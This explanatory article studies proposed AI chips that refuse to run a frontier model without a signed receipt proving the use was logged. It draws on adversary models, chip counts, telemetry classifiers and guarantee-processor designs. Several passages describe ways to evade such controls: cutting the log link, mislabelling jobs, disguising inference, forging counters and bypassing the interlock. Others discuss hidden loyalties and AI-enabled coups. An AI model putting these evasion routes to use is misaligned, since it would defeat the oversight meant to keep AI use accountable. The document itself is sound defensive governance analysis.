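# AI chips that run a model only after receiving proof that the use was logged

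## What a log receipt is and what a chip can check

A receipt-gated chip is a proposed AI accelerator, the processor that does most of the arithmetic in a modern AI system. It would run a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) only after checking a signed receipt showing that the use was recorded in a log nobody can edit without being detected. The aim is to stop anyone, including people who work for the company that owns the model, from using it in secret. Nobody has built such a chip, and there appears to be no complete published design, although most of the parts exist in some form.

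Suppose an engineer at an AI company wants its newest model to help her plant a hidden instruction in the next one, so that the next model will favour her. Because she has administrator rights on the servers, she can switch off the logging software on an ordinary server, use the model and delete the traces. On a server with receipt-gated chips, she can still switch off the logging, but then her request arrives without a receipt and the chip does not run the model. She could get a receipt by submitting an entry to the log. The chip does not evaluate whether her request is a good one, so it would then run the model, and the model might help her, but the entry would remain for a colleague or an auditor to find.

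### The browser as precedent

Web browsers already enforce a similar rule. When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these files, and a careless or dishonest authority can issue one in a bank's name to someone else. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that exposes such certificates. The authority sends each new certificate to the logs, and each log returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. The authority attaches these promises to the certificate. Independent monitors read the logs and tell the owner of a web address about new certificates for it, so the owner can spot any that were unauthorised.

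Browsers enforce logging. Chrome accepts a certificate only if it carries promises from at least two logs, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days, and the logs must belong to at least two different operators. If the promises are missing, Chrome blocks the connection and shows the user a full-page warning, according to *Certificate Transparency*, published by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. The rule covers certificates issued after 30 April 2018. SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED* (2023) reported that in March 2023 browsers rejected over 150,000 certificates that Amazon's authority, DigiCert, Microsoft and others had issued within two days, and the affected sites needed new ones.

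A receipt-gated accelerator would play the browser's role of checking for proof of logging, but it could not simply copy the browser. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) found that no major browser checks whether a log contains the certificate. Browsers accept the log's promise to include it, which a dishonest log can break. Chrome also stops enforcing the rule if its list of approved logs is 70 days old, and administrators can exempt chosen addresses or authorities. Such exemptions are reasonable on the web, where the administrator is usually on the user's side. In an AI company, the administrator may be the person the check is meant to stop, so the chip would have to refuse to run in situations where Chrome would allow a connection.

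### What is inside an AI server, and who controls it

An AI server is a computer that holds several accelerators. An ordinary processor, the host, runs the operating system, starts jobs, and passes programs and data to the accelerators. Each accelerator has its own fast memory, which holds the model's weights while the model runs. The weights are the many billions of numbers that define the model. A network card connects the server to other servers and to the storage where the weights are normally kept. All these parts run firmware, low-level code that the part's maker normally signs.

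The firm that owns the server controls the host completely. Its administrators can replace the operating system and every program on it, including the logging software, and they also configure the network card. The accelerator, however, can be built to load only firmware signed by its maker, though the owner still decides when to install updates. Proposals put the check in or next to the accelerator mainly because it is the only part of the server that administrators do not fully control. But the owner can still physically open the hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that commercial versions of these security features are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

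Developers use accelerators for training and inference. Training produces a model's weights by running the model over a very large body of data and adjusting them as it goes. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a request, such as the engineer's secret question. Existing law has concentrated on training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the threshold regimes it surveyed attach no obligation to inference. A log of uses would therefore record activity that these thresholds don't cover.

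Both kinds of work reach the accelerator as long series of matrix multiplications. No label on them marks a frontier model, let alone a question that an engineer wants to hide. What the chip can do reliably is cryptography, and two tools matter here:

- A hash is a short string computed from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can in practice find a second file with the same one.
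- A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder signed exactly that message.

Checking a signature takes little silicon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by James Petrie in which each licence-checking circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand copies would use less than 1% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100 accelerator.

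A chip that stores the log's public key can confirm that a receipt came from that log. If the chip can also hash the data that arrives in its memory, it can confirm that the receipt refers to the weights and request it was given. To stop anyone from reusing an old receipt, it can generate a random single-use number (a nonce) for each request and require the receipt to contain it. But the chip cannot tell whether the log entry is accurate. If an engineer logs a request as "translation of a press release" when it is something else, the signature is still valid and the hash still matches. To catch the false description, someone has to read the log, and the entry has to contain enough information to reveal the mismatch.

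### A receipt, a licence and an attestation

Proposals for controlling AI chips use several kinds of signed statement that are easily confused. A log receipt is a signed statement that a given entry is in a given log, and the chip can check it without trusting whoever delivers it. A licence is a signed permission for a particular chip to do a limited amount of work, which the issuer can refuse to grant. CNAS compares it to the product keys that unlock commercial software, except that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew it periodically. An attestation is a statement of which software a machine has loaded, signed with a key held in the hardware. It is often used with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator. Attestation is already routine in some places. According to CNAS, Google uses on-chip mechanisms to verify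 remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

A log can record something that nobody permitted. Treitz recounts that investigators found multiple rogue web certificates from the authority Symantec in the public logs. Logging gave the investigators evidence, but it did not make the certificates legitimate or prevent Symantec from issuing them. Similarly, the engineer who logs her request truthfully holds a valid receipt even though nobody has approved the request.

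A chip can also have permission to run without anyone recording how it is used. Suppose a regulator licenses a chip for three months, up to some very large number of operations. The engineer's question uses a tiny part of that allowance and the licence stays valid throughout, but no one has a record of what she asked.

Attestation can prove which software a server has loaded, but that doesn't guarantee that requests are being logged. Suppose a server proves in the morning that it has loaded the company's approved software, including the logging module, and in the afternoon an engineer cuts its connection to the log. The attestation is still true, but requests may now go unlogged. Attestation would be much more useful if the approved software were written to stop whenever it couldn't reach the log, though the protection would then come from that rule in the software. A receipt or licence doesn't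 by itself show which software is running.

Whether a log's signed statement is a receipt or a licence depends partly on whether the log's operator may refuse entries. Anyone can submit a certificate to a Certificate Transparency log. But if the operator of a log for AI use may refuse entries, the operator can stop the chips from running a model, even if the signed statements are called receipts.

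### Where the idea came from

*crypto fed computation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed an early version of this idea. Locks inside the chip would slow it to a small fraction of its speed, or stop it, if it no longer received a steady stream of cryptographic keys. In one variant, the chip pays for each block of computation by destroying tokens on a public ledger. This resembles a log receipt because the hardware waits for evidence that a public record exists. However, the author was unsure how reliably the hardware could verify the payment and how to rule out a forged confirmation. The ledger would also show only amounts of computation. The post adds that the chip's requests could include other facts as long as nobody can fake them, which is a demanding condition.

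The reports of 2024 were mostly about permission to use a chip. CNAS, responding to the smuggling of AI chips past export controls, proposed a hardened security module that would block a chip if it lacked up-to-date firmware or, where required, an up-to-date licence. It estimated that this would take the leading firms 18 months to 4 years. Ansari cites *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, published the same year by Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, for the point that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic over its links, and that added logic could limit these according to a licence. He also considers this the weakest route against a determined adversary, since the counters exist for debugging and are reachable through firmware. In April, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) argued that a firmware update could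 bring a minimal licensing scheme to existing chips within a year, if they have certain common security features.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an unsigned memo posted in August 2024 on the website of deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, proposed sealing an auxiliary processor in with the accelerator to check a range of rules. An interlock would force the accelerator's instructions to pass through that processor first. The listed rules include caps on training, limits on data and a valid licence for computations of a certain size, but none requires a log entry. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues published an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), the same month and a fuller account, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), in April 2025. The fuller account calls the auxiliary device a guarantee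 processor and credits the original concept to David "davidad" Dalrymple. Since the processor's rules would be programmable, one of them could presumably be "run this model only with a receipt". Adding such a rule is probably the shortest path from the published designs to a receipt-gated chip.

The timetable has been optimistic. The August memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, and the engineering volume of the later series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), called for something deployable by 2027. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip metering as "requires R&D", his category for mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

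### What exists in October 2026

Public append-only logs already work at the scale of the web. Accelerators with confidential computing, NVIDIA's version of a TEE, also exist. But Ansari examined the May 2026 documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that none lets a customer of its AI service verify that a request ran inside a TEE. He attributes this to product decisions, since the technology exists. He found no vendor offering certificates that hardware would attach to each output, and estimated that these are roughly five to ten years away.

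No published design seems to make an accelerator wait for a log receipt before running a model. Among those that come close on the chip side, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that an operator declare, when loading a job, whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights and usage data will be. It also suggests that compliant chips check signed certificates from their neighbours to confirm that the whole cluster follows the same protocol. The declaration is made before the run, as a receipt requires, but a receipt also needs a log to record it in.

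*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) specifies a certificate for every answer a model gives, containing the time and the hashes of the query, response and weights. A security chip in the device signs the certificate, which then goes into an append-only store. *EigenAI* (2026) has the model's operator sign a "receipt" for the input and output and publish it where others can prove it is present. If someone challenges the result, verifiers can rerun the computation. That would catch an operator who cheats a customer. But an engineer who secretly queries the model has no customer, so nobody would know there was anything to challenge.

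Both systems also have to write the record after the model has answered, because the record includes a hash of the answer. Someone can therefore get an answer and skip writing the record. This leaves no gap in the store, because its chain links only the certificates that someone created.

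## Deciding whom the check must stop

The engineer who wanted to keep one conversation secret had administrator rights on the servers. A check that stops her may not stop someone who wants the same secrecy and has much more control over the hardware. A designer therefore has to pick an adversary early, because that choice determines who should run the log, who should hold the signing keys and how much physical tampering the chip has to withstand. Four adversaries cover most of the range, from least to most powerful: an employee with ordinary access, an administrator, the company's leadership, and a state.

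The chip can only prevent unlogged use, so stopping someone who logs a harmful request depends on a person reading the log and having the power to act on it.

### Employees and administrators

An ordinary employee reaches the model through the company's own tools, such as a chat page or a coding assistant, and cannot change the servers. Normal logging software already records what she asks, so a receipt-gated chip adds almost nothing. Detection afterwards is usually enough to deter her, because she could be fired and prosecuted, but it is not enough when one answer does permanent harm. If the model helps her write malware and she releases it that evening, a reviewer who reads the log days later can only help the investigation. Stopping her in time would require a separate safeguard that screens requests before the model answers them.

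A receipt-gated chip is best suited to stopping an administrator, who, like the engineer, controls the host software. Because the host carries every message between the chip and the log, the chip can't assume that those messages are genuine. It therefore needs the nonce and the hash, and it must refuse to run without a receipt even when she has only cut the connection. The log has to sit on machines that she doesn't administer, or she could collect a genuine receipt and then delete the entry. If these conditions hold, detection afterwards works about as well against her as against the ordinary employee, since her superiors presumably want to know what she did.

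### Covert and overt adversaries

When the adversary owns the hardware, much depends on whether it minds being caught. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the engineering volume of the flexHEG series, distinguishes covert adversaries, which try to get around a rule only if they can do so undetected, from overt adversaries, which break it openly.

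One classification treats an AI company under domestic regulation as a covert adversary, meaning one that would break the rules only in secret. The same goes for a state whose compliance others are verifying under a treaty, because if the state broke the treaty openly there would be nothing left to verify. But if the hardware is supposed to enforce a promise about the future, the state might break that promise either secretly or openly.

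Covert and overt adversaries call for different casings. Against a covert adversary, tampering only has to leave marks that an inspector will find. But suppose a state promises to keep its training runs below some size for five years, then in the third year announces that it is leaving the agreement and orders its engineers to remove the guarantee processors. Inspectors would learn nothing new from broken seals. The promise holds only if the device permanently disables the accelerator before anyone can bypass the rule or extract the keys. A receipt-gated chip must likewise stop working when someone tampers with it, because an overt adversary doesn't care if others know it is running the model unlogged.

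Petrie and Aarne would accept a check that can be circumvented, as long as circumventing it isn't worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, saying that surprise inspections made cheating less worthwhile. The convention is an awkward example because it has no formal inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme for years after joining. Detection deters a covert adversary only if the adversary expects to be caught.

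### A company's leadership

The leaders of an AI company physically control its data centres, or can give orders to the people who do. They can have a server taken out of its rack and opened in a laboratory. Unless outsiders run the log, the leaders also control it and employ the people who read it. Unlike an engineer, they mostly have no superiors to worry about.

So the receipts would have to come from a log outside the company, the casing would have to show tampering, and outside inspectors would have to count and examine the chips. Detection afterwards would then probably be enough for a company that is cutting corners to save money. Petrie and Aarne expect such a company to trust only a few employees with the secret, because any of them might become a whistleblower, and to tamper with only as many devices as it could plausibly report as lost. They also cite Volkswagen, where dozens of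 employees took part in modifying cars to pass emissions tests. That case seems less reassuring than the general argument, since the cheating lasted for years before outside testers exposed it.

Some leaders might want power as well as money. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work, so a small group might manage without them. The paper names three dangers: AI systems that are loyal to an institution's leaders, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. The engineer could try to give an AI system a hidden loyalty, at some risk. A chief executive is better placed to bring about all three, since he can decide who uses the newest model,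 how many chips they get and which safeguards apply to them.

Detecting misuse afterwards is a weak defence against leaders planning a coup, who would act covertly while they prepared and stop caring about discovery once they had won. An auditor would have to find the relevant log entries during the preparation, understand them, and take them to someone who still had the power to intervene. Even a complete log could therefore be useless if outsiders read it only once a year.

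### A state

A state can hold the chips and also have legal power over the company that makes them. It might order the maker to sign firmware that skips the check. The chip would accept that firmware as genuine, and inspectors would find no broken seal.

A state also has more people. Petrie and Aarne suppose that it could put hundreds of specialists on a covert effort and thousands on an overt one. It may also help design the safeguard, and could steer the casing towards a design with a weakness only it knows about. They concede that it may be very hard to protect against such weaknesses with confidence. A check meant to resist a state would therefore need signing keys that no single government can commandeer, chips that rival governments have examined, and a casing that disables the device when it is attacked.

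Whether detection is enough depends on who detects the violation. Other states can respond to a treaty violation with sanctions or by dropping their own restraint, so a reliable and fairly quick warning may be all they need. The state's own citizens are in a worse position, because the courts and police who would normally act on the evidence may answer to the adversary.

Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could plant a flaw in the guarantee hardware to sabotage another country's accelerators, either by shutting them down on a signal or by introducing subtle errors. Chips that wait for log receipts are open to a simpler attack, since anyone who can take the log offline can stop every chip that depends on it.

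### A project that needs ten thousand chips

Most published designs for controlling chips are meant to stop a large adversary. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of licence-checking circuits in each accelerator, mainly to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. The main adversary in his threat model is a well-funded group outside government that wants to unlock the chips covertly, such as a clandestine project with $1 billion and serious hardware expertise. The harder case, which he calls the ambitious one, is a state that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them. That state may have helped to design or manufacture the chips, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

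The design is suited to stopping an adversary who runs stolen chips in a shielded building with no internet connection. An "off" signal can't reliably reach those chips, so each licensing circuit blocks its part of the chip unless it has recently received a licence. The attacker would have to defeat most of these circuits on a chip without damaging the logic beside them, and repeat this on thousands of chips.

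*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets its scope in a similar way. It covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months and excludes smaller activity to avoid intruding on it. That scale is about right for rules about training. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, and Petrie and Aarne count 2,048 chips used over 56 days to train the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.

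### A secret deployment that needs eight

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. The French model Mistral Large 4 is a useful example because its size is public, while the leading American developers generally keep the sizes of their models secret. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters, with 52 billion active at a time. The model consists of many specialised sub-networks and uses only a few for each token (a word or piece of a word). According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, it picks four out of 128 at each step and adds one that is always in use. The server still has to keep all the sub-networks in memory, because it might need any of them for the next token.

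Operators usually compress the weights to save memory. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, 1.05 trillion parameters take up 525 GB. That would fit on seven H100s, which have 80 GB of memory each, with 35 GB left for the conversations in progress. But Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, puts the published 4-bit file at about 610 GB, probably because some parts of the model stay at higher precision. That file needs eight H100s, or one standard server. Other people have compressed the model further, but Lautier notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much this reduces quality.

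| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | 80 GB chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (calculated) | 1,050 GB | 14 |
| 4 (calculated) | 525 GB | 7 |
| 4 (published file) | about 610 GB | 8 |
| 2 (published files) | 302 to 378 GB | 4 or 5 |
| 1 (published file) | 233 GB | 3 |

Compressing a model to 4 bits seems to do little harm to its answers. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3*, a guide to running Mistral AI's previous large model, says that the 4-bit version performs about as well as the 8-bit one, except on inputs of more than roughly 64,000 tokens. The server can also be an older one. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) says that the 4-bit version of this 675-billion-parameter model runs on one server with eight A100s, a chip that NVIDIA launched in 2020.

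The estimate of how much the engineer could get out of one server with eight H100s in a day is based on the chip's specifications and some assumptions about how well she uses it.

- **One conversation at a time.** For each token the server has to read the active weights from memory, which is 52 billion parameters at half a byte each, or 26 GB. An H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second. If each chip holds a slice of the model and they work in turn, the limit is about 130 tokens per second. Assuming she reaches half of that, the server writes about 5.6 million tokens a day, or around 4 million English words.
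- **About 25 conversations at once.** The server can now share much of the memory reading between conversations, so arithmetic matters more. A token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 104 billion. Eight H100s can do about 8 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Assuming she gets only 1% of that, because spare memory is short and her set-up is untuned, the server writes about 770 tokens per second, or 66 million a day.

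Both figures exclude the time the server spends reading its input, which can be substantial. Even so, at the slower estimated speed, she would need less than two days to generate 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each to slip into the next model's training data.

Some very dangerous projects need more than one server. Suppose a group of leaders wanted 1,000 copies of the model working around the clock, each writing 30 tokens per second. On the faster estimate, one server supports about 25 copies, so they would need 40 servers, or 320 chips. That many would be hard to hide in an office, but it is about 3% of the 10,000 chips in Petrie's threat model.

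Thresholds on computation are even further from catching this. At 66 million tokens a day, the single server does about 7 × 10^18 operations daily, so it would need around 4,000 years to reach the EU's training threshold of 10^25 operations.

The other defences are also weaker against a project that needs few chips. A $1 billion project that needs only eight could spend $125 million on unlocking each one. Eight chips are easy to report as lost or broken because hardware often fails. Meta's training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Petrie and Aarne report that confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. A few trusted people could run the server, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers than at Volkswagen. Company insiders may not have to unlock anything, because the company's chips already have valid licences for its ordinary work.

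A scheme that reliably stops an unauthorised training run may not stop a small secret deployment. Chips that require proof of logging therefore have to apply the check even on a single server. If the check exempted clusters below a few hundred chips, it would exempt an engineer running a model in secret, and quite possibly her chief executive. Either of them could also use a few old servers without the check, if they could get the weights onto them.

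## Deciding which computations need a receipt

Even on a single server, only some jobs should need a receipt. A company might want a record whenever its newest model answers a question, but not when a team tests a driver or runs a weather simulation. It is hard to tell from the work itself which jobs need one, because it reaches the chip as unlabelled matrix multiplications. These make up over 90% of the arithmetic in a language model (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*), but much scientific software relies on them too.

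A designer needs to define which uses require a receipt and choose a trigger, meaning something the hardware can measure that reveals such a use.

### Testing a definition on hard cases

A rule that requires a receipt whenever a frontier model answers a person is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model writes answers to many problems, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, but it happens inside a training run and no person asked for them. If the rule exempts training, an engineer who wants to avoid logging a question can add it to the problem set. If every answer needs a receipt, one training run could need millions. A possible compromise is one receipt per batch, containing a hash of all the problems, so that an auditor could later demand the list and find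 the engineer's question.

Batch evaluation causes a similar problem, because developers often run a model through thousands of test questions overnight with nobody waiting for a reply. The 10,000 documents that the engineer wants to slip into the next model's training data would also be generated in an overnight batch. So the definition has to cover any output computed from a frontier model's weights, whether or not a person is waiting for it.

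Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one's answers, makes it harder to decide which models should require a receipt. Producing the large model's answers is inference and clearly needs logging. But the small model may end up with many of the large one's abilities, and its weights won't match any on a list of frontier models.

Ordinary small models should be exempt, or the log would fill with entries about models that anyone can download. The hardware should judge a model's size by the memory it occupies, which is a much better sign than the amount of arithmetic it does per token. Mistral Large 4, for example, uses only 52 billion of its 1.05 trillion parameters for each token, so it does about as much arithmetic per token as a mid-sized model.

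Scientific computing should be exempt as well, but users could disguise AI jobs as scientific ones. If the chip accepts a job's label, an engineer can put a question to a model without a receipt by labelling the job as chemistry. Ansari points out that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling.

### Metering all work

Requiring a receipt for every computation would avoid these distinctions. The chip would run for a fixed time, or a fixed number of operations, and then stop until it got a receipt for the next block. The engineer couldn't avoid the requirement by disguising the work, and the rule would apply equally to one server and to ten thousand chips.

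However, a meter measures only how much work a chip does. At about 65 tokens per second, the slower estimate for a server with eight H100s, a receipt for one minute of "driver testing" would cover 3,900 tokens of secret output, or about 2,800 words. Each receipt would have to include a hash of the job's inputs so that an auditor could ask to see them. Auditors could also compare the total metered work with the log.

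The unit used to measure the allowance also matters. Petrie and Aarne warn that if a chip counts its own clock cycles, the owner can secretly leave it idle and save the allowance for later. A secure clock would prevent this by making the allowance expire even if unused. The larger problem is that people who have nothing to do with frontier models would need a log entry for every simulation and debugging session, and all of that work would stop if the log went down.

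Metering works best against harms that grow with the amount of computing. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) applies it to AI agents, which are systems that act on someone's behalf. People affected by an agent spend a special currency to support or oppose letting it run. If there is enough support, a signed licence gives the agent a computing budget, which rises with net support up to a safety ceiling that contributors can't raise. Each side's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, so five supporters who contribute 4 units each have a combined score of 100 and beat one objector who contributes 36 units and scores 36.

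The proposal is theoretical and covers only agents whose effects are reversible and grow with the amount of computing they use. The engineer's project meets neither condition, because a few thousand well-chosen documents need very little computing and their effect on the next model may be impossible to undo.

### Recognising inference from its traces

Another option is for the hardware to work out what kind of job it is running, since training and inference leave different traces. Chips training one model together each work on different data and constantly share the resulting adjustments, whereas chips answering separate requests have little reason to communicate. This difference may fade as developers learn to train over slower connections, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Large training runs also make many chips start and stop together.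 When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, the data centre's power use jumped by tens of megawatts.

Inference has its own pattern of chip use. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic circuits busy and draws a lot of power. It then generates the answer one token at a time and spends much of its time waiting for memory.

Earlier classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but the operators weren't trying to fool them. Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026 and found no systematic tests against deliberate disguise. Two experiments have since included such tests.

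In June, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once per second, they read nine counters built into NVIDIA chips, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They used data from 1,404 runs to build a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to detect model training. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise model training and retrained the classifier to catch them. To see how it would handle a new trick, they tested it on a family of disguises left out of its training data.

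For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200 accelerator and recorded the current ten million times per second, for five seconds at a time. They tested 17 open models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Training stood out mainly because power draw drops briefly when the chip updates the weights. The drop occurs because memory speed limits that step.

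| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 9 NVIDIA models, up to 8 chips at a time | 1 H200 |
| Recordings | 1,404 | 930 ordinary, 680 disguised |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% (training or not) | 97% (training, inference or non-AI; ordinary recordings) |
| Disguises left out of the classifier's training | 92.2% on average | at least 99% for three of four |
| Hardest disguise | 43% | 48 to 88%, depending on the model |

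In both experiments, the hardest disguise to detect was one where the operator retrains only a small add-on to the model and hides those short updates among long stretches of inference. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their detection rate for it to at least 98% by adding a rule that looks for the drop in power. They also compare their results with a 98.2% average that they attribute to the June study's tests on unseen disguises, but that figure is the June study's overall accuracy. The comparable average is 92.2%.

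Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it, which helps the detector. The difference arises because training also calculates adjustments to the model, which takes twice as much work as running it. An operator can slow this work down or dilute it, but the model won't learn without it. In the September experiment, the disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%.

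Both experiments tested whether training could be disguised as another computation, but a receipt-gated chip has to catch inference disguised as something else, such as training or a physics simulation. Neither experiment tested this, and I expect inference to be easier to hide. Training includes a step that its operator can't leave out. Someone hiding inference has no such step to conceal and can add unrelated work to change the overall pattern. The extra work slows her down, but the delay may not matter to her.

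Rahman and Tajdari's WAVE system told different kinds of inference apart with 87% to 93% accuracy. It relied on detailed performance counters, and reading them made the work take 13 to 54 times as long.

Speed is also a problem for a chip that has to refuse a job before running it. Both classifiers can work with five seconds of data. In that time the engineer's server would write about 325 tokens, enough for a short answer. The chip could therefore stop a long job partway through, but it would finish a short one before classifying it.

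Mistakes would also be frequent. The June classifier raised false alarms on about 3% of the time windows it examined. If a recogniser of inference had the same false alarm rate and judged each half-minute separately, a chip doing exempt work would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. In practice, the errors would probably cluster in a few unusual programs, whose owners would get far more false alarms than that.

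When it is unclear whether a computation needs a receipt, a chip could slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) presents four on-chip controls that restrict resources such as cache and memory access. They cut AI performance by up to 80% and take effect within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. Slowing the chip makes false alarms less disruptive, but it does little to hinder a small project. With an 80% cut, the engineer would need about nine days to write her 10,000 documents instead of less than two.

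The recogniser also needs reliable readings. According to Monfared and colleagues, someone who controls the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current chips. They tried sending the chip timed puzzles, because a late answer suggests that something else is occupying it. But this shows only that the chip is busy. Readings from a probe on the power cable are harder to fake, but an inspector has to install and guard the probe.

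### NVIDIA's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has already sold chips that recognise a particular kind of work and slow it down. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. NVIDIA released a card that detected the memory-access pattern of mining Ethereum, then the most profitable currency to mine on such cards, and cut the mining speed by about half. It soon added the limiter to other models.

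Within weeks of the limiter's first release, NVIDIA mistakenly published a test version of its driver that removed the restriction. Independent programmers then wrote mining software that bypassed part of the limit. In August 2021 one program, NBMiner, raised the limited cards from about 50% to about 70% of their full Ethereum mining speed. Miners regained full speed in May 2022, about 15 months after the launch. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, which made the limiter unnecessary.

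NVIDIA had an easier task than the designer of a receipt-gated chip. It had to recognise one public algorithm with an unusual memory pattern, whereas language models come in many designs, which their developers change constantly. The miners also had to run at nearly full speed to make money, so even a partial limit hurt them. But the limiter depended partly on driver software that the card's owner could replace, and miners had good reason to share the workarounds they found, while the engineer would have to keep her method to herself.

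### A processor on the data path

Recognizing a computation is guesswork partly because the observer never handles the data, but the guarantee processor in the flexHEG designs would handle it. This processor can run checking programs, keep time, generate random numbers and verify signatures, so it could check a receipt. Because it is much simpler than an accelerator and contains no trade secrets, its designers could publish the whole design. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing three from different manufacturers and letting the majority decide, so that no single manufacturer could corrupt the result.

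All data and instructions for the accelerator pass through the interlock, so it can hash every input and hold back any job that arrives without a receipt. The interlock doesn't depend on how the accelerator works, which makes the design easier to adapt to new chips.

Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for the interlock is the network card, which connects the accelerator to other servers. Recent cards handle up to 100 GB per second, already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits, and can read the accelerator's memory directly. Other manufacturers can replace them with their own cards, as Amazon does in its version of a large NVIDIA system. Amazon already uses its cards as a security boundary between customers.

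An interlock in the network card can be bypassed, because the host in an ordinary server also sends data to the accelerators directly. The engineer could load the weights from a drive inside her server and type her question at its keyboard, and the interlock would have nothing to inspect. To prevent this, the server's designers would have to route the host's traffic through the card as well. Having the card read the accelerator's memory wouldn't reliably solve the problem, because a sophisticated attacker might falsify what the card reads. As of April 2025, NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode also blocked other devices from reading that memory.

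The interlock has to encrypt whatever leaves the sealed casing, or someone could alter the data between two accelerators or attach an unapproved chip to the cable. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost by assuming 75 simple operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte and comparing the total with the 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second that an H100 can perform:

share of the chip = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15)

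| Traffic | Bandwidth | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, which joins accelerators in a server | 900 GB/s | about 3% |
| The accelerator's own memory | 3,000 GB/s | about 11% |
| PCIe, the route to the wider network | 128 GB/s | about 0.5% |

The published formula for PCIe uses the memory bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s, which would give the same 11% as for memory. Using the 128 GB/s stated elsewhere gives about 0.5%, which matches the published total. The memory figure matters only if the memory lies outside the seal. All three estimates are rough, and dedicated encryption circuits could do the encryption without slowing the accelerator. Ansari still considers it an open question how much passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor would reduce overall performance.

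The boundary could also be drawn further out, around the whole data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The devices hash everything that passes, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash. Nobody has to decide which jobs count. But the engineer could write her 10,000 documents on one server and train the next model on them in the same building, and only her short instructions would cross the boundary. The devices also record traffic without holding it back for a receipt.

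### Declaring the computation

A guarantee processor could require the operator to state what the accelerator is about to do. Petrie and Aarne describe this statement as a compute graph, which lists each operation, the blocks of memory it reads and writes, and any transfers to other chips. The operator could submit the whole graph before the job starts or declare each operation as it happens.

The guarantee processor would check the graph by repeating random samples of the declared work. Suppose it can repeat one operation in 192, roughly the share that Petrie and Aarne have in mind for one of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. An engineer who misdescribes a single operation then has a 99.5% chance of going undetected. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator runs about ten kernels (small programs) per second, or 1,000 in under two minutes. If the engineer misdescribes all 1,000, the chance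 that the sample includes none of them is about 0.5%.

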